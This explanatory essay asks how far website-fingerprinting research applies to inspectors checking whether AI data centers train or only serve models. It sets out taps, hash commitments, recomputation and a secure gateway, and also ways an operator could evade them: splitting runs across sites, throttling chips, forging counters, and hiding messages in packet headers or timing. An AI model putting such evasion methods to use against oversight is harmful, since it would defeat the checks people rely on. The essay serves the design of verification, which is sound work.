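# How well the website-fingerprinting threat model fits the inspection of AI data centers

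## The eavesdropper on a web user and the inspector of a data center

Website fingerprinting uses the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets to guess which website a person is visiting. It is a branch of traffic analysis, the much older practice of inferring what messages contain from their outward pattern. Researchers have studied website fingerprinting for over twenty years, mostly because it threatens people who rely on anonymity software. They now know a good deal about how well it works and how much defenders can weaken it with padding, meaning dummy traffic or deliberate delay.

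Inspectors of AI data centers may one day need a similar skill. Suppose two rival states agree to stop training large new AI models but let existing ones keep serving customers. One state declares that a building full of AI chips only serves existing models. The other wants to check, but the operator (the company or state that owns and runs the building) will not let a foreign official read customers' messages or copy the model. The inspector therefore has to rely on workload classification, which means deciding from external measurements whether the chips are training a model, serving one or doing something else.

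The two settings are similar enough that anyone who asks whether such inspection could work, or whether a cheat could disguise the traffic, is likely to turn to the fingerprinting results. Whether those results apply depends on the threat model, which states who the opponents are, what each wants, what each can see and do, and what resources each has. In both settings, the hider is the party that wants its activity to stay unrecognised, and the observer is the party that tries to recognise it.

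### What encryption leaves visible

HTTPS, the standard encryption of the web, hides the text of a page but not the network addresses of the two computers, so an observer on the line can often identify the site easily. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the destination from that observer by sending all traffic through one company's server. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company can then see both the customer and the site. Tor, short for The Onion Router, is a free network designed so that nobody can see both. It passes traffic through three relays, which are computers that volunteers run. A tutorial from Karlstad University counted about 7,000 relays in the network. The operator of the first relay, called the guard, can see the user's address but not the site, and the operator of the last,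 called the exit, can see the site but not the user. The middle relay handles only traffic from these two. The user's software wraps each message in layers of encryption and each relay removes one, so no single relay can connect the user with the page.

Tor also cuts all data into cells of 512 bytes, so the size of a single cell reveals nothing. But an observer near the user can still learn a lot from the number of cells, their direction, and the bursts and pauses between them. A browser first fetches the text of a page, then requests the pictures, scripts and fonts listed in it, so the pattern of traffic depends on how the page is built. Cui and colleagues sort the clues into timing, length, order, bursts, direction and coarse totals such as overall bandwidth. Some classifiers use only direction, representing a page load as a sequence of +1s for outgoing packets and -1s for incoming packets.

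The basic attack is ordinary machine learning. The observer lists the pages he wants to recognise and loads each one many times over Tor on his own machine, because no page loads in quite the same way twice. *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) used 20 to 40 loads per page. He records the traffic from each load (a "trace") and labels it with the page he loaded. He then trains a classifier to predict the label from the length, direction and spacing of the packets. Finally, he records the victim's traffic and runs the classifier on it to guess which page the victim loaded. The attack need not take much computing. The Karlstad University tutorial compares an early method that took 4,937 hours of processor time with a later one that took 156 seconds and still identified monitored pages close to 95% of the time under laboratory conditions.

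The standard observer in fingerprinting research is local and passive. He is local in that he is close enough to the user to know who the user is: on the home router, at the internet provider or at the guard relay. He is passive in that, as Juarez and colleagues define him, he can listen but cannot add, drop or change packets. He also cannot decrypt them, because if he could read the page, he would not need to guess which page it was. He sees only one end of the connection. An observer at both ends could match the traffic going in against the traffic coming out, which is a different attack. Because the observer only listens, the user has no sign that he is there.

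Researchers test this observer in one of two settings. In a closed world, the user visits only pages on the observer's list. In an open world, the user may visit any page, including pages absent from the classifier's training data, so the classifier must also be able to label a trace "none of these". The open world is much more realistic and much harder for the classifier. Most of the well-known accuracy figures come from closed-world tests. The first attack on Tor, by Herrmann and colleagues in 2009, identified the right page 3% of the time among 775 pages, and by the early 2010s two teams had passed 90% among 100 pages. The later tests were easier because they used fewer pages, but Juarez and colleagues also report a rise to about 55% on Herrmann's own data, so the classifiers had improved too.

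### What training and serving send between machines

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it over an enormous body of data. Serving a model, which engineers call inference, means running it with the weights fixed to return answers. An agreement could sensibly treat the two differently, because businesses and hospitals may already depend on the models in service, whereas the next large training run could produce a system whose abilities nobody has yet examined. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control among the dangers that might lead even rivals to negotiate. It adds that a state may refuse to hold back if it cannot trust the other to do the same, which explains the interest in checking compliance.

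Training and serving produce different traffic because large training runs split the data among many copies of the model. At each step, every copy computes gradients, one small correction for every weight, from its share of the data. The copies must combine these gradients before the next step to keep their weights from diverging, so at every step the machines exchange an amount of data comparable in size to the model itself. Copies that serve customers have no gradients to combine, and each answers requests independently of the others.

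In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate how much data a node (a group of chips that work as one machine) must transfer to train or serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In training, the node must both send and receive the gradients, which are corrections to the weights. At two bytes per correction, the gradients come to about 1.34 terabytes, so a training step every ten seconds requires roughly 260 gigabytes per second. A node of 72 chips that serves the same model might handle 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, per chip per second, which at two bytes per token requires about 1.4 megabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call these estimates imprecise, but an error of a factor of two hardly matters when training requires over a hundred thousand times as much bandwidth as serving.

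They also measured the traffic on hardware. Two nodes with two chips each exchanged about 1 gigabyte per second in training and about 10 kilobytes per second when serving text. Generating images raised the serving traffic to peaks of 700 kilobytes per second, and loading a model onto the chips briefly pushed traffic above the limit of 1 megabyte per second that they propose. The test was very small, and its text model fitted on one node. Companies often spread one copy of a model over dozens of chips on many nodes, and those chips have to exchange data with each other.

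This last point determines where an inspector would have to measure. Inside a tightly wired group of chips, training and serving both produce heavy traffic, because both split the model across chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), traffic within a server is therefore unlikely to distinguish them, and job size, a cruder clue, is also unlikely to work. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for many days, but a state that is in effect the only customer can split it into several jobs that look harmless.

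An inspector who took the eavesdropper's position, on the one line that leaves the premises, would miss the gradient traffic, which most sharply separates training from serving. Engineers call the traffic between a data center and the outside world north-south and the traffic among the machines inside it east-west. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, north-south links carry users' prompts, the model's answers and administrators' commands, while gradients travel on the east-west links. The inspector could still learn a great deal by reading the contents of the north-south traffic, but that would no longer resemble website fingerprinting.

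Some workloads do not fall clearly on one side. The hundred-thousandfold gap applies to pretraining, the long first phase in which all of a model's weights change. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success, consists largely of inference with a modest amount of weight adjustment, and some methods that need fewer resources adjust only a small fraction of the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a traffic limit would stop either kind of training. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the design of verification systems, raises the more basic objection that even a correct figure for the share of chips in training reveals little about compliance with more detailed rules, and calls for evidence about each job instead. This objection seems right for a rule about which models may run, or for what purpose, but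 is much weaker if the rule is simply "no large pretraining runs".

### Who has to prove what

The literature on inspection usually refers to a Prover and a Verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the Prover as the party that tries to show credibly that it is following an agreement, and the Verifier as the party that examines all the available information to judge whether it is. Under a treaty between equals, each state would play both roles. Baker and colleagues split the task into checking that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. Telling training from serving matters for both checks, since a forbidden training run could be declared under a false description or not declared at all.

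A web user has no duty to tell the eavesdropper anything, whereas a data center operator who stays silent has probably already broken the agreement. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The inspector can also ask for more than a view of the wires, such as network taps, which copy the traffic on a link without disturbing it, or recomputation, which re-runs a sample of the declared work on other chips to check whether the recorded outputs match.

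However, each side distrusts the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) requires that the Prover cannot smuggle significant amounts of information past its proposed device, and that the Verifier cannot use the device to extract the Prover's proprietary secrets. An honest operator therefore has much to conceal, but it still wants the inspector to recognise its activity correctly, unlike Tor users, who do not want their activity recognised whether or not they are doing anything wrong.

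### What exists in late 2026

No international agreement limits the training of AI models or sends inspectors into data centers. The closest arrangement in the United States is a voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported in September. By early December, the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Monitoring by auditors the companies hire is quite different from inspection by a rival power.

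The United States and China are holding talks and plan to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump declared in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Several governments and companies have joined a French-led declaration on AI safety, which Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes as non-binding. People who design inspection regimes know this and frame their question conditionally. In a post, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) draws on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties to ask what inspection an AI treaty would need if there were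 one.

Most of the machinery has only been proposed. Cankaya and colleagues present a design for a gateway device and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of verification and say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or seriously tested. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

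A few inspection prototypes exist. The traffic monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin built works end to end, but they call it trivially spoofable because its software runs on the operator's own machines. They also credit two engineering groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, with prototypes of physical taps. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a device behind a tap that computes a short code from the passing traffic. Fingerprinting has a long record of experiments on a live network with real websites, while inspection has design papers and a handful of small trials, none of them against an operator with a state's resources. This difference is much of the reason it is tempting to borrow from fingerprinting research.

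### The two models side by side

The two literatures use the same words for opposite parties, which adds an avoidable risk to borrowing results. In a fingerprinting paper, the "attacker" is the eavesdropper and the "defender" is the user or the user's software. In a paper on inspection, the attacker is typically an operator who tries to slip a forbidden workload past the checks, and the inspector is on the defending side. A "successful attack" therefore means that the observer recognised the activity in a fingerprinting paper, but that the observer failed to recognise it in an inspection paper. A reader who carries over a sentence such as "the defense held" without translating it will get the result backwards. "Observer" and "hider" are neutral terms that keep their meaning in both settings.

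The word "fingerprint" can also cause minor confusion, because in the title of the design by Cankaya and colleagues it refers to a hash rather than a guess based on the shape of traffic. A hash is a short code that identifies the exact contents of a message, so that nobody can later alter the record unnoticed.

| | Website fingerprinting | Inspection of an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Who hides | A person who browses over Tor, usually with no special skill or budget | An operator that is breaking the agreement, possibly with a state behind it |
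| Who watches | Someone near the user's connection, such as an internet provider, without the user's knowledge | A treaty body or rival state, with the operator's knowledge and under agreed terms |
| What is secret | Which page the user loads | Whether the chips do forbidden work; also the weights, data and customer messages of honest operators |
| Who controls the endpoints | The user runs the browser, and somebody else runs the website | The operator runs the machines at both ends of every internal link |
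| Who writes the rules | Tor's developers set the protocol, and the observer takes it as he finds it | The parties negotiate what the operator must declare and what the inspector may measure |
| What padding costs | Bandwidth and slower pages, at the expense of users and of the volunteers who run relays | Network capacity and perhaps idle chips, at the expense of an operator that owns both |
| What follows an accusation | Often nothing that the user hears of; at worst, punishment with no chance to contest the guess | A demand for records or an explanation, which the operator can answer, and possibly a dispute between states |

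## How much the hider controls

A hider's chances of avoiding recognition depend on what it can change. Six things matter in both settings. The first two are the traffic's shape, meaning how much data flows in which direction, and its timing. The hider may also control the far end of the connection, so that the machines at both ends can cooperate in a disguise. It may be able to carry out the activity itself in a way that produces different traffic. It may be able to interfere with the measuring instrument. Finally, it may influence the examples used to train the observer's classifier.

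Website-fingerprinting research focuses on the shape and timing of traffic because a web user controls little else, but someone who rents or owns AI chips controls much more.

| | Tor user alone | Tor user with a cooperating relay | Customer renting cloud chips | Operator or state that owns the facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of traffic | Mostly the outgoing side | Both directions, as far as the relay | Traffic among the rented machines | All traffic in the building |
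| Timing | When requests leave | Both directions, as far as the relay | When jobs run and how fast | The schedule of the whole facility |
| Far end | No | The relay, but not the website | The other rented machines | Every machine inside |
| Activity itself | Which page to load | Which page to load | Software and model | Software, model, hardware and layout |
| Measuring instrument | No | No | No, the provider owns the meters | Possibly, since it sits on the premises |
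| Observer's examples | No | No | Little, since the provider can run its own tests | A great deal, unless inspectors gain access |

### The web user, with and without a relay

A Tor user acting alone controls the requests their browser sends. The user can delay requests, send extra ones or load a second page in the background to obscure the trace. But most of the data in a page load travels towards the user, who cannot add dummy packets to the stream a web server sends.

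A cooperating relay can help the user pad traffic in both directions. It sends dummy packets that the user's software discards, and it discards the user's dummy packets before they reach the website. The relay has to sit beyond the observer, who would otherwise see the traffic without its padding. Since the observer may be running the guard relay, the middle relay is the natural choice. Padding can add or delay packets but cannot remove any, so loading a page full of large pictures always produces at least as much traffic as the pictures require.

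Even with the help of padding, the user has no influence over the eavesdropper's examples, because the eavesdropper can turn on the same padding when he loads the pages himself.

### The customer who rents chips

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records on their largest customers, check what kind of work those customers do and cut off any that break the rules. The cloud company would then act as an intermediary between the customer and the regulator, much as a bank does in enforcing money-laundering law.

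The customer writes the software that runs on its rented machines, so it can change the activity but not the provider's record of what it rented. Heim and colleagues sort the provider's data by how easily a customer could falsify them. Names, addresses and payment details are fairly easy to fake. The number of chips and the hours of use are very hard or impossible to alter, because the provider measures them to bill the customer. Power use, traffic between machines and the load on each chip fall in the middle. A customer can change these readings by changing its workload, but will probably lose performance. The code and data would show what the customer is running, but providers normally cannot inspect them.

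The bill is a crude record, but it helps the provider decide which customers to examine more closely. A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order (since revoked), would have occupied tens of thousands of the best chips then available for about three months, and few customers rent on that scale. The provider can also produce its own examples for a classifier by running known jobs on each hardware configuration large enough for such a run, since it offers only a few.

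Heim and colleagues point out that the more thoroughly a customer hides its work, the more efficiency it loses. They suggest that when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars, this loss may be enough to rule out many disguises. That seems plausible for a company that has to make a profit, but less plausible for a government that wants the model for strategic reasons.

A customer can also split a job, such as a training run, across several accounts or providers instead of disguising it. Each bill is then accurate but covers only part of the job. This resembles "structuring" in finance, where a criminal breaks one large payment into several small ones, each below the amount that a bank must report.

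Heim and colleagues consider it fairly easy to detect a customer splitting a training run to stay under a computation threshold within one provider, because the provider can see all of its own machines. Detection is much harder across providers, since competitors would have to share sensitive information about their clients. Heim and colleagues are reassured mainly by the number of providers a customer would need. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much computation as the one before. If the threshold lies just above the current generation, a customer that wants to train the next one unnoticed must split the run among more than ten providers, and few companies are large enough to take a share. They also want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, in case a customer trains a model for a while with one provider and continues with another.

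This reassurance weakens over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. A run that had to be split into ten pieces to stay under the regulator's threshold would fit into roughly one piece two years later, unless the regulator had lowered the threshold.

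### The operator that owns the building

Some AI companies run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with a provider. Heim and colleagues would hold in-house providers to the same duties as other providers, but the check is weaker when provider and customer are the same company, because the hider then owns the records that a tenant could not alter.

Scher and Thiergart consider the hardest version of this case, in which a state has physical access to its chips and may spend billions of dollars on evading the agreement. The state is the only customer for its chips, so it can divide a run without deceiving a provider, whether the pieces run at the same time, one after another or in several buildings. They give the example of a run on 100,000 chips divided among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Even if this cost 30% more than using a single site, they argue, a state determined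 to cheat could easily afford it.

Inspectors can partly counter an operator who splits a training run into successive jobs. A new model starts with random weights. If the operator must generate these from an agreed random seed, the inspector can regenerate them and confirm that the run began from scratch rather than from a partly trained model from an earlier job. This check only helps with jobs that the operator declares as training, and a cheating operator may well declare them as something else.

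The largest difference from website fingerprinting is that the operator can choose how to do the computation. A Tor user needs a particular page and can disguise its traffic, but the website's owner decides how the page is built. An operator wants a trained model and can produce it in many ways. It decides how many chips share the work, how hard each of them runs and how often they exchange results. For example, a training method that exchanges gradients less often leaves less traffic to hide. These choices change the real traffic, so the operator does not need to cover it with padding.

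The known differences between training and serving therefore deserve some caution, because engineers observed them at companies that were trying to save money and had no reason to hide. Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that a state could only train a model in the way that companies now find cheapest. Their example is chip utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a job uses. If training averaged 40% and serving 20%, a state could slow its training until the two figures matched, but the run would need twice as long or twice as many chips. It is unclear whether the state could control its chips precisely enough to fool a classifier, though they think it somewhat likely. They would like verification to make a violation more than a hundred times as costly, and a doubling falls far short of that.

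The operator also has more influence over the examples. An inspector who trains a classifier at home has to use his own country's chips, software and models, and the operator's may differ in all three. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The operator would run its usual permitted workloads while the inspectors read the code and recorded power use and network traffic. Afterwards, the inspectors would only check that the readings stayed close to this baseline. A cheating operator would then have to imitate particular workloads on particular machines, which is much harder than producing something that roughly resembles serving.

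However, the operator would be running the demonstration, so the inspectors would need to know that the chips were running the code shown on the screen. Scher and Thiergart concede that this could be difficult. The inspectors would also need fresh examples from the operator whenever it introduced a substantially different workload, whereas an eavesdropper does not depend on the hider for examples.

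### Whether the readings are genuine

An eavesdropper has little reason to doubt his recording, because his own equipment counted the packets that crossed the line, including any padding the user added. An inspector's instrument, however, may spend years in the hider's building, connected to the hider's cables and power supply. The inspector therefore has to establish that the readings are genuine before interpreting them. Designers of seismic stations for nuclear test bans faced the same problem, because the stations had to stand on the territory of the state being monitored.

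An operator that disguises its training by slowing it down loses time throughout the run, whereas one that can falsify the meter may train at full speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists both threats. An adversary could alter its computations to confuse a classifier, or it could attack the meters and the protected areas of chips to forge the data. The instruments already inside AI chips offer little protection against tampering. According to Monfared, Ganji and colleagues in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), anyone with privileged control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chips' activity counters.

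Baker and colleagues distinguish security features built into the chips from separate devices attached to them. Built-in features could give the fullest view of what a chip is doing, but the inspector would have to trust the chip's suppliers. Separate devices, such as network taps and power meters, are easier to design securely and to add to existing machines. Both sides would vet the taps, and physically secured computers would analyse the data. Baker and colleagues still expect operators to be able to circumvent both kinds of check until research has made substantial progress.

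A genuine reading can also be incomplete. A tap on one cable doesn't pick up traffic on a second cable or a hidden radio link. Scher and Thiergart therefore want cameras and physical inspections to confirm that nobody has moved chips, added connections or changed the equipment. They put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions when they wrote, and thought that producing enough sensors to cover every chip could take from many months to a couple of years.

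### What limits the operator

All this makes the operator far better able to hide than a Tor user. But an operator under inspection has a known name and address and few others are like it, whereas a Tor user is one of a great many and can move to another connection. The operator must also hide for much longer. A Tor user needs only a few seconds to load a page, while the activities that concern Baker and colleagues occupy thousands of AI chips for several months, and the operator must hide them the whole time.

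The hider also needs advanced chips, and when Scher and Thiergart wrote, fewer than 20 facilities in the world made the most advanced ones. An agreement could register each new chip at the factory and track it to a declared data center. They consider this more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Chips made before the registry began are harder to account for.

Splitting a run among small sites makes it harder to detect by looking for unusual power use. A very large data center is difficult to conceal, but a site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centers worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Splitting the run does not help the operator evade the registry, because the run still needs the same number of chips.

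Chip time inside a declared building is also finite. If the inspector can confirm that permitted work used nearly all of it, too little remains for a forbidden run. This accounting is never exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations may have involved 1.5 × 10^25. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a cheat might exploit such a gap. Even so, the operator cannot use more chip time than the building has, whatever it does to the traffic.

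Finally, an operator needs staff, whereas a Tor user can keep a secret alone. A forbidden run spread over 20 sites needs engineers and technicians at each one, and some of them will probably understand what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose guarantees of asylum for whistleblowers, reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places. None of this requires new technology, but how well it would work is uncertain. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on how well they can lie. A state can choose its staff for loyalty, but it has to find more loyal people if its disguise is more elaborate.

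## What the inspector may see, demand and change

An operator's control over its building is less of an advantage if an inspector can come inside. An eavesdropper on a Tor user is limited to the line near the user and cannot ask for better access, but an inspector's access depends on what the two states agree to. In order of increasing access, the inspector could measure traffic volumes outside the fence, read meters inside it, tap the links, recompute samples, or physically inspect the site.

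### From the fence to the server room

At the lowest level of access, the inspector measures only how much encrypted traffic enters and leaves the site, so the operator concedes almost nothing. A rival state might even collect these figures without permission, since Baker and colleagues list signals intelligence among the methods that may work without the operator's cooperation.

The figures are only mildly informative. In a study of network taps, Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips serving a model at full capacity sends out about 0.77 gigabits per second, most of it the formatting around each token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. If a site that size supposedly served customers at full capacity but sent out a small fraction of this, the inspector would have reason to ask why. But the estimate covers only answers to customers, and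 the real mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data center is still an open question. An operator could also make up a shortfall with dummy traffic.

Meters inside the building can measure power closer to the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the readings with the work the operator declares. The inspector might detect hidden work if declared jobs run more slowly than they should, if the chips draw more power than those jobs need, or if the detailed pattern of the readings looks wrong. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* mentions a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model judged whether a chip was training or serving from its power use, load, memory, clock speed and temperature. For this kind of monitoring, the operator has to accept foreign devices in its building and reveal something about how efficiently it runs its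 models. Baker and colleagues think the inspector may need a sensor for every chip to keep the margin of error small. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

What a tap picks up depends on where it sits. The inspector could tap the outside links, which carry prompts and answers, the links between groups of chips, which carry gradients, or the links to storage, which show what datasets and models the chips load and when they save a partly trained model. Cankaya's tap study estimates that tapping the outside links would cost about 0.01% of the price of the data center, even if traffic were a hundred times the estimated volume. Taps on the internal links would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%, and those between chips would have to sample because there is too much traffic to record in full.

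A tap on an encrypted link shows only the shape of the traffic. Baker and colleagues therefore consider taps useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. In the tap study, Cankaya expects much of the traffic at the edge of the building to be readable already, because companies usually remove the customer's encryption at servers elsewhere. In a separate paper, Cankaya and colleagues instead assume that traffic arrives encrypted and that a gateway just inside the building decrypts it. If they are right, a tap in front of the gateway puts the inspector in much the same position as a website-fingerprinting eavesdropper, while a tap behind it collects plain text.

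Recomputation requires much more from the operator, which must keep a full record of its traffic and submit the inputs, model weights and code for any job the inspector selects. Physical inspection is even more intrusive, but all the equipment inside the fence depends on it. Cankaya's system overview assumes constant monitoring of the perimeter, the tap cables, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Sensors would also monitor for suspicious radio signals and sound, and would send the inspector only an alarm. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected state have accompanied inspectors continuously for decades.

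### Checking a record without reading it

Taps and recomputation work best together because the tap binds the operator to a record of its traffic before the operator knows which parts the inspector will check. In the system overview, Cankaya describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. The tap computes a hash, the short code that identifies exact contents, for each group of packets. It sends the inspector only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator the same hashes, so that the operator can compare them with its own copy of the traffic and confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
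2. Both sides note the time at which each hash arrives. In Cankaya's tap study the tap stamps the time itself, but a dishonest tap could hide information in the last digits of a timestamp.
3. The operator stores the traffic, or enough information to regenerate it, and writes a manifest that declares which job each stretch of hashes belongs to.
4. The inspector picks hashes at random, possibly long afterwards, and sends his selection over a one-way link to a sealed room in the operator's building.
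5. The operator supplies the data behind those hashes, along with the model weights, software versions and other settings. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes and the manifest.
6. The computers re-run the work, compare the results with the recorded outputs and check whether the agreement permits the job. They release a result only if they all agree. If they find no problem, the result may be just a list of the hashes they checked.

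The room would hold at least three sets of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one from a third party. Each side can use fast commercial chips that it does not trust for the heavy work if a simpler, trusted computer supervises them. The supervisor gives the fast chip the inputs but withholds the output the operator has claimed, so a compromised chip has to do the calculation and cannot just copy it.

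The random choice lets the inspector learn a lot from a few checks. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and every check of a false record exposes it, the chance that *n* checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 300 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 1% of its records. If the operator falsifies only 0.1%, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. A larger data center does not require more checks, because the total number of records makes no difference. But the same percentage is more computation at a larger site. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is what 100 chips can do.

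The condition that every check exposes a false record is hard to meet. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might construct data and code that reproduce a result it had never computed, and that the inspector would need further tests to detect this. Sampling tests only the declared work, so the inspector must also account for the chips' time to rule out a hidden job.

A failed check does not always imply cheating. If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the job or its settings, or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers in the room give different results, nothing leaves the room and both sides investigate. The inspector could use its computer to cause such a mismatch deliberately, which would leak one bit of information each time, so Cankaya wants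 the two sides to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

### The Secure Gateway Device and the wider system

The Secure Gateway Device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would handle the first part of this procedure at the building's connection to the outside world. It is meant to stop an operator from sending the results of undeclared work out through that connection, but it would not directly prevent the work. A state that trained a forbidden model inside would still have the model, though it would need another way to use it or remove it.

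The device changes traffic as well as recording it. Every packet has a header with delivery information, and some header fields can take almost any value. An operator could hide messages in these values, so the device overwrites them with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing the numbers, each commits to a secret value before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two values. An operator could also send a message through the pauses between packets, so the device holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. It then hashes their contents.

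The operator has to know exactly which data each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the model sends a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the operator has to retrieve both prompts to reproduce it. The two sides can change how many packets each hash covers. Fewer packets per hash means more hashes to store, while a single hash for a month's traffic would take a month of recomputation to check.

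Cankaya and colleagues assume, but do not design, physical safeguards that make the device the only way for data to leave the building. They focus on traffic from a model that serves customers. The device is still a concept. Their Python simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. They cite faster equipment that others have built for similar tasks, but acknowledge that their design needs empirical validation.

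The low-trust system overview is a plan for a complete inspection system that would include such a gateway. Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. It assumes two rival states with the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world, neither of which trusts chips the other has made. It also assumes that both want to avoid getting caught, which helps the inspector because only one check has to detect the cheating. The system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to install.

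Cankaya would draw the monitored boundary for serving around groups of a few hundred chips, so that the heavy traffic within each group never crosses a tap. Training needs either a much larger boundary or taps that can handle gradients. In an optional memory test, the inspector fills a machine's memory with random data and then demands random pieces of it at short notice. If the machine had kept something else in that space, it would have to fetch the missing piece from another device and would answer late. Filling the working memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

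### Where guessing stops

Website fingerprinting exists because the observer cannot read the traffic, and Juarez and colleagues note that decryption would make it unnecessary. *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (Goldberg, Wang and Wood, 2020) also excludes attacks that reveal information by changing how the user's computer or the website behaves. Without these two restrictions, an observer would have little reason to infer an activity from its traffic patterns.

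The website-fingerprinting model fits an inspector outside the fence quite well because, like the attacker in that model, he can only watch encrypted traffic and guess. An inspector with meters inside the building still faces a classification problem, but he reads power and temperature instead of packets and can compare the readings with a declaration.

The website-fingerprinting model no longer fits once the inspector can use commitments and recomputation. In one respect he sees less than an eavesdropper, because he receives hashes instead of packets, and the operator can re-time those hashes to remove any pattern in their spacing. But he can later demand the data behind any hash. The closest equivalent on the web would be a user who had to keep a sealed copy of every page and open a few whenever the eavesdropper asked. The eavesdropper would not need a classifier, and disguising the traffic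 would not help unless the user could also explain it.

The observer in the standard fingerprinting model also lacks the inspector's power to change traffic. A gateway that imposes its own schedule removes timing signals that a passive observer could only try to interpret, and some proposals also cap the bandwidth between groups of chips. An inspector with this much access might still use traffic patterns to choose which jobs to examine first, but would not have to base an accusation on them.

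### When the access falls short

States may refuse some of this access during negotiations, and the equipment may miss things even when they agree to it. The inspector would then have to rely more on indirect evidence. How much he would resemble an eavesdropper would depend on what access the states refused or what the equipment missed.

Trade secrets are an obvious reason for refusal. The sealed room handles model weights and customers' data on computers that the inspector's side has built, and Cankaya's system overview warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. Hashes can also leak information. A hash cannot be reversed, but an inspector could hash many likely answers and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a hash covered only a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens, one specialised chip could identify the sequence in under a month. This is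 a form of fingerprinting, with a list of possible texts in place of a list of websites. The remedy is to put at least ten tokens in each message or hash many packets together.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. They let the operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. These proofs are still slow. The system overview cites a method that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a fairly small language model over 2,048 tokens. Without the room or such proofs, the inspector could not check what the hashes stood for and would have to go back to meters and traffic volumes.

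Customers' privacy creates a similar difficulty, because the operator's record contains their prompts and the model's answers. Whether the law lets a company keep these conversations for a year probably varies from case to case, according to Cankaya's tap study, and a short retention period would limit the inspector to recent work. Storage is affordable, since Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's traffic from a site with 100,000 chips would take up at most about 1,260 petabytes, on disks costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

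Some chips can keep encryption keys in protected areas that even the machine's owner cannot read. This protects customers, but it also means an operator could not hand over the keys even if it wanted to. Cankaya expects Nvidia's plans to make encryption between chips more common. An inspector who tapped an encrypted link without the keys would be almost a true eavesdropper, and fingerprinting research would again be relevant to what he could learn.

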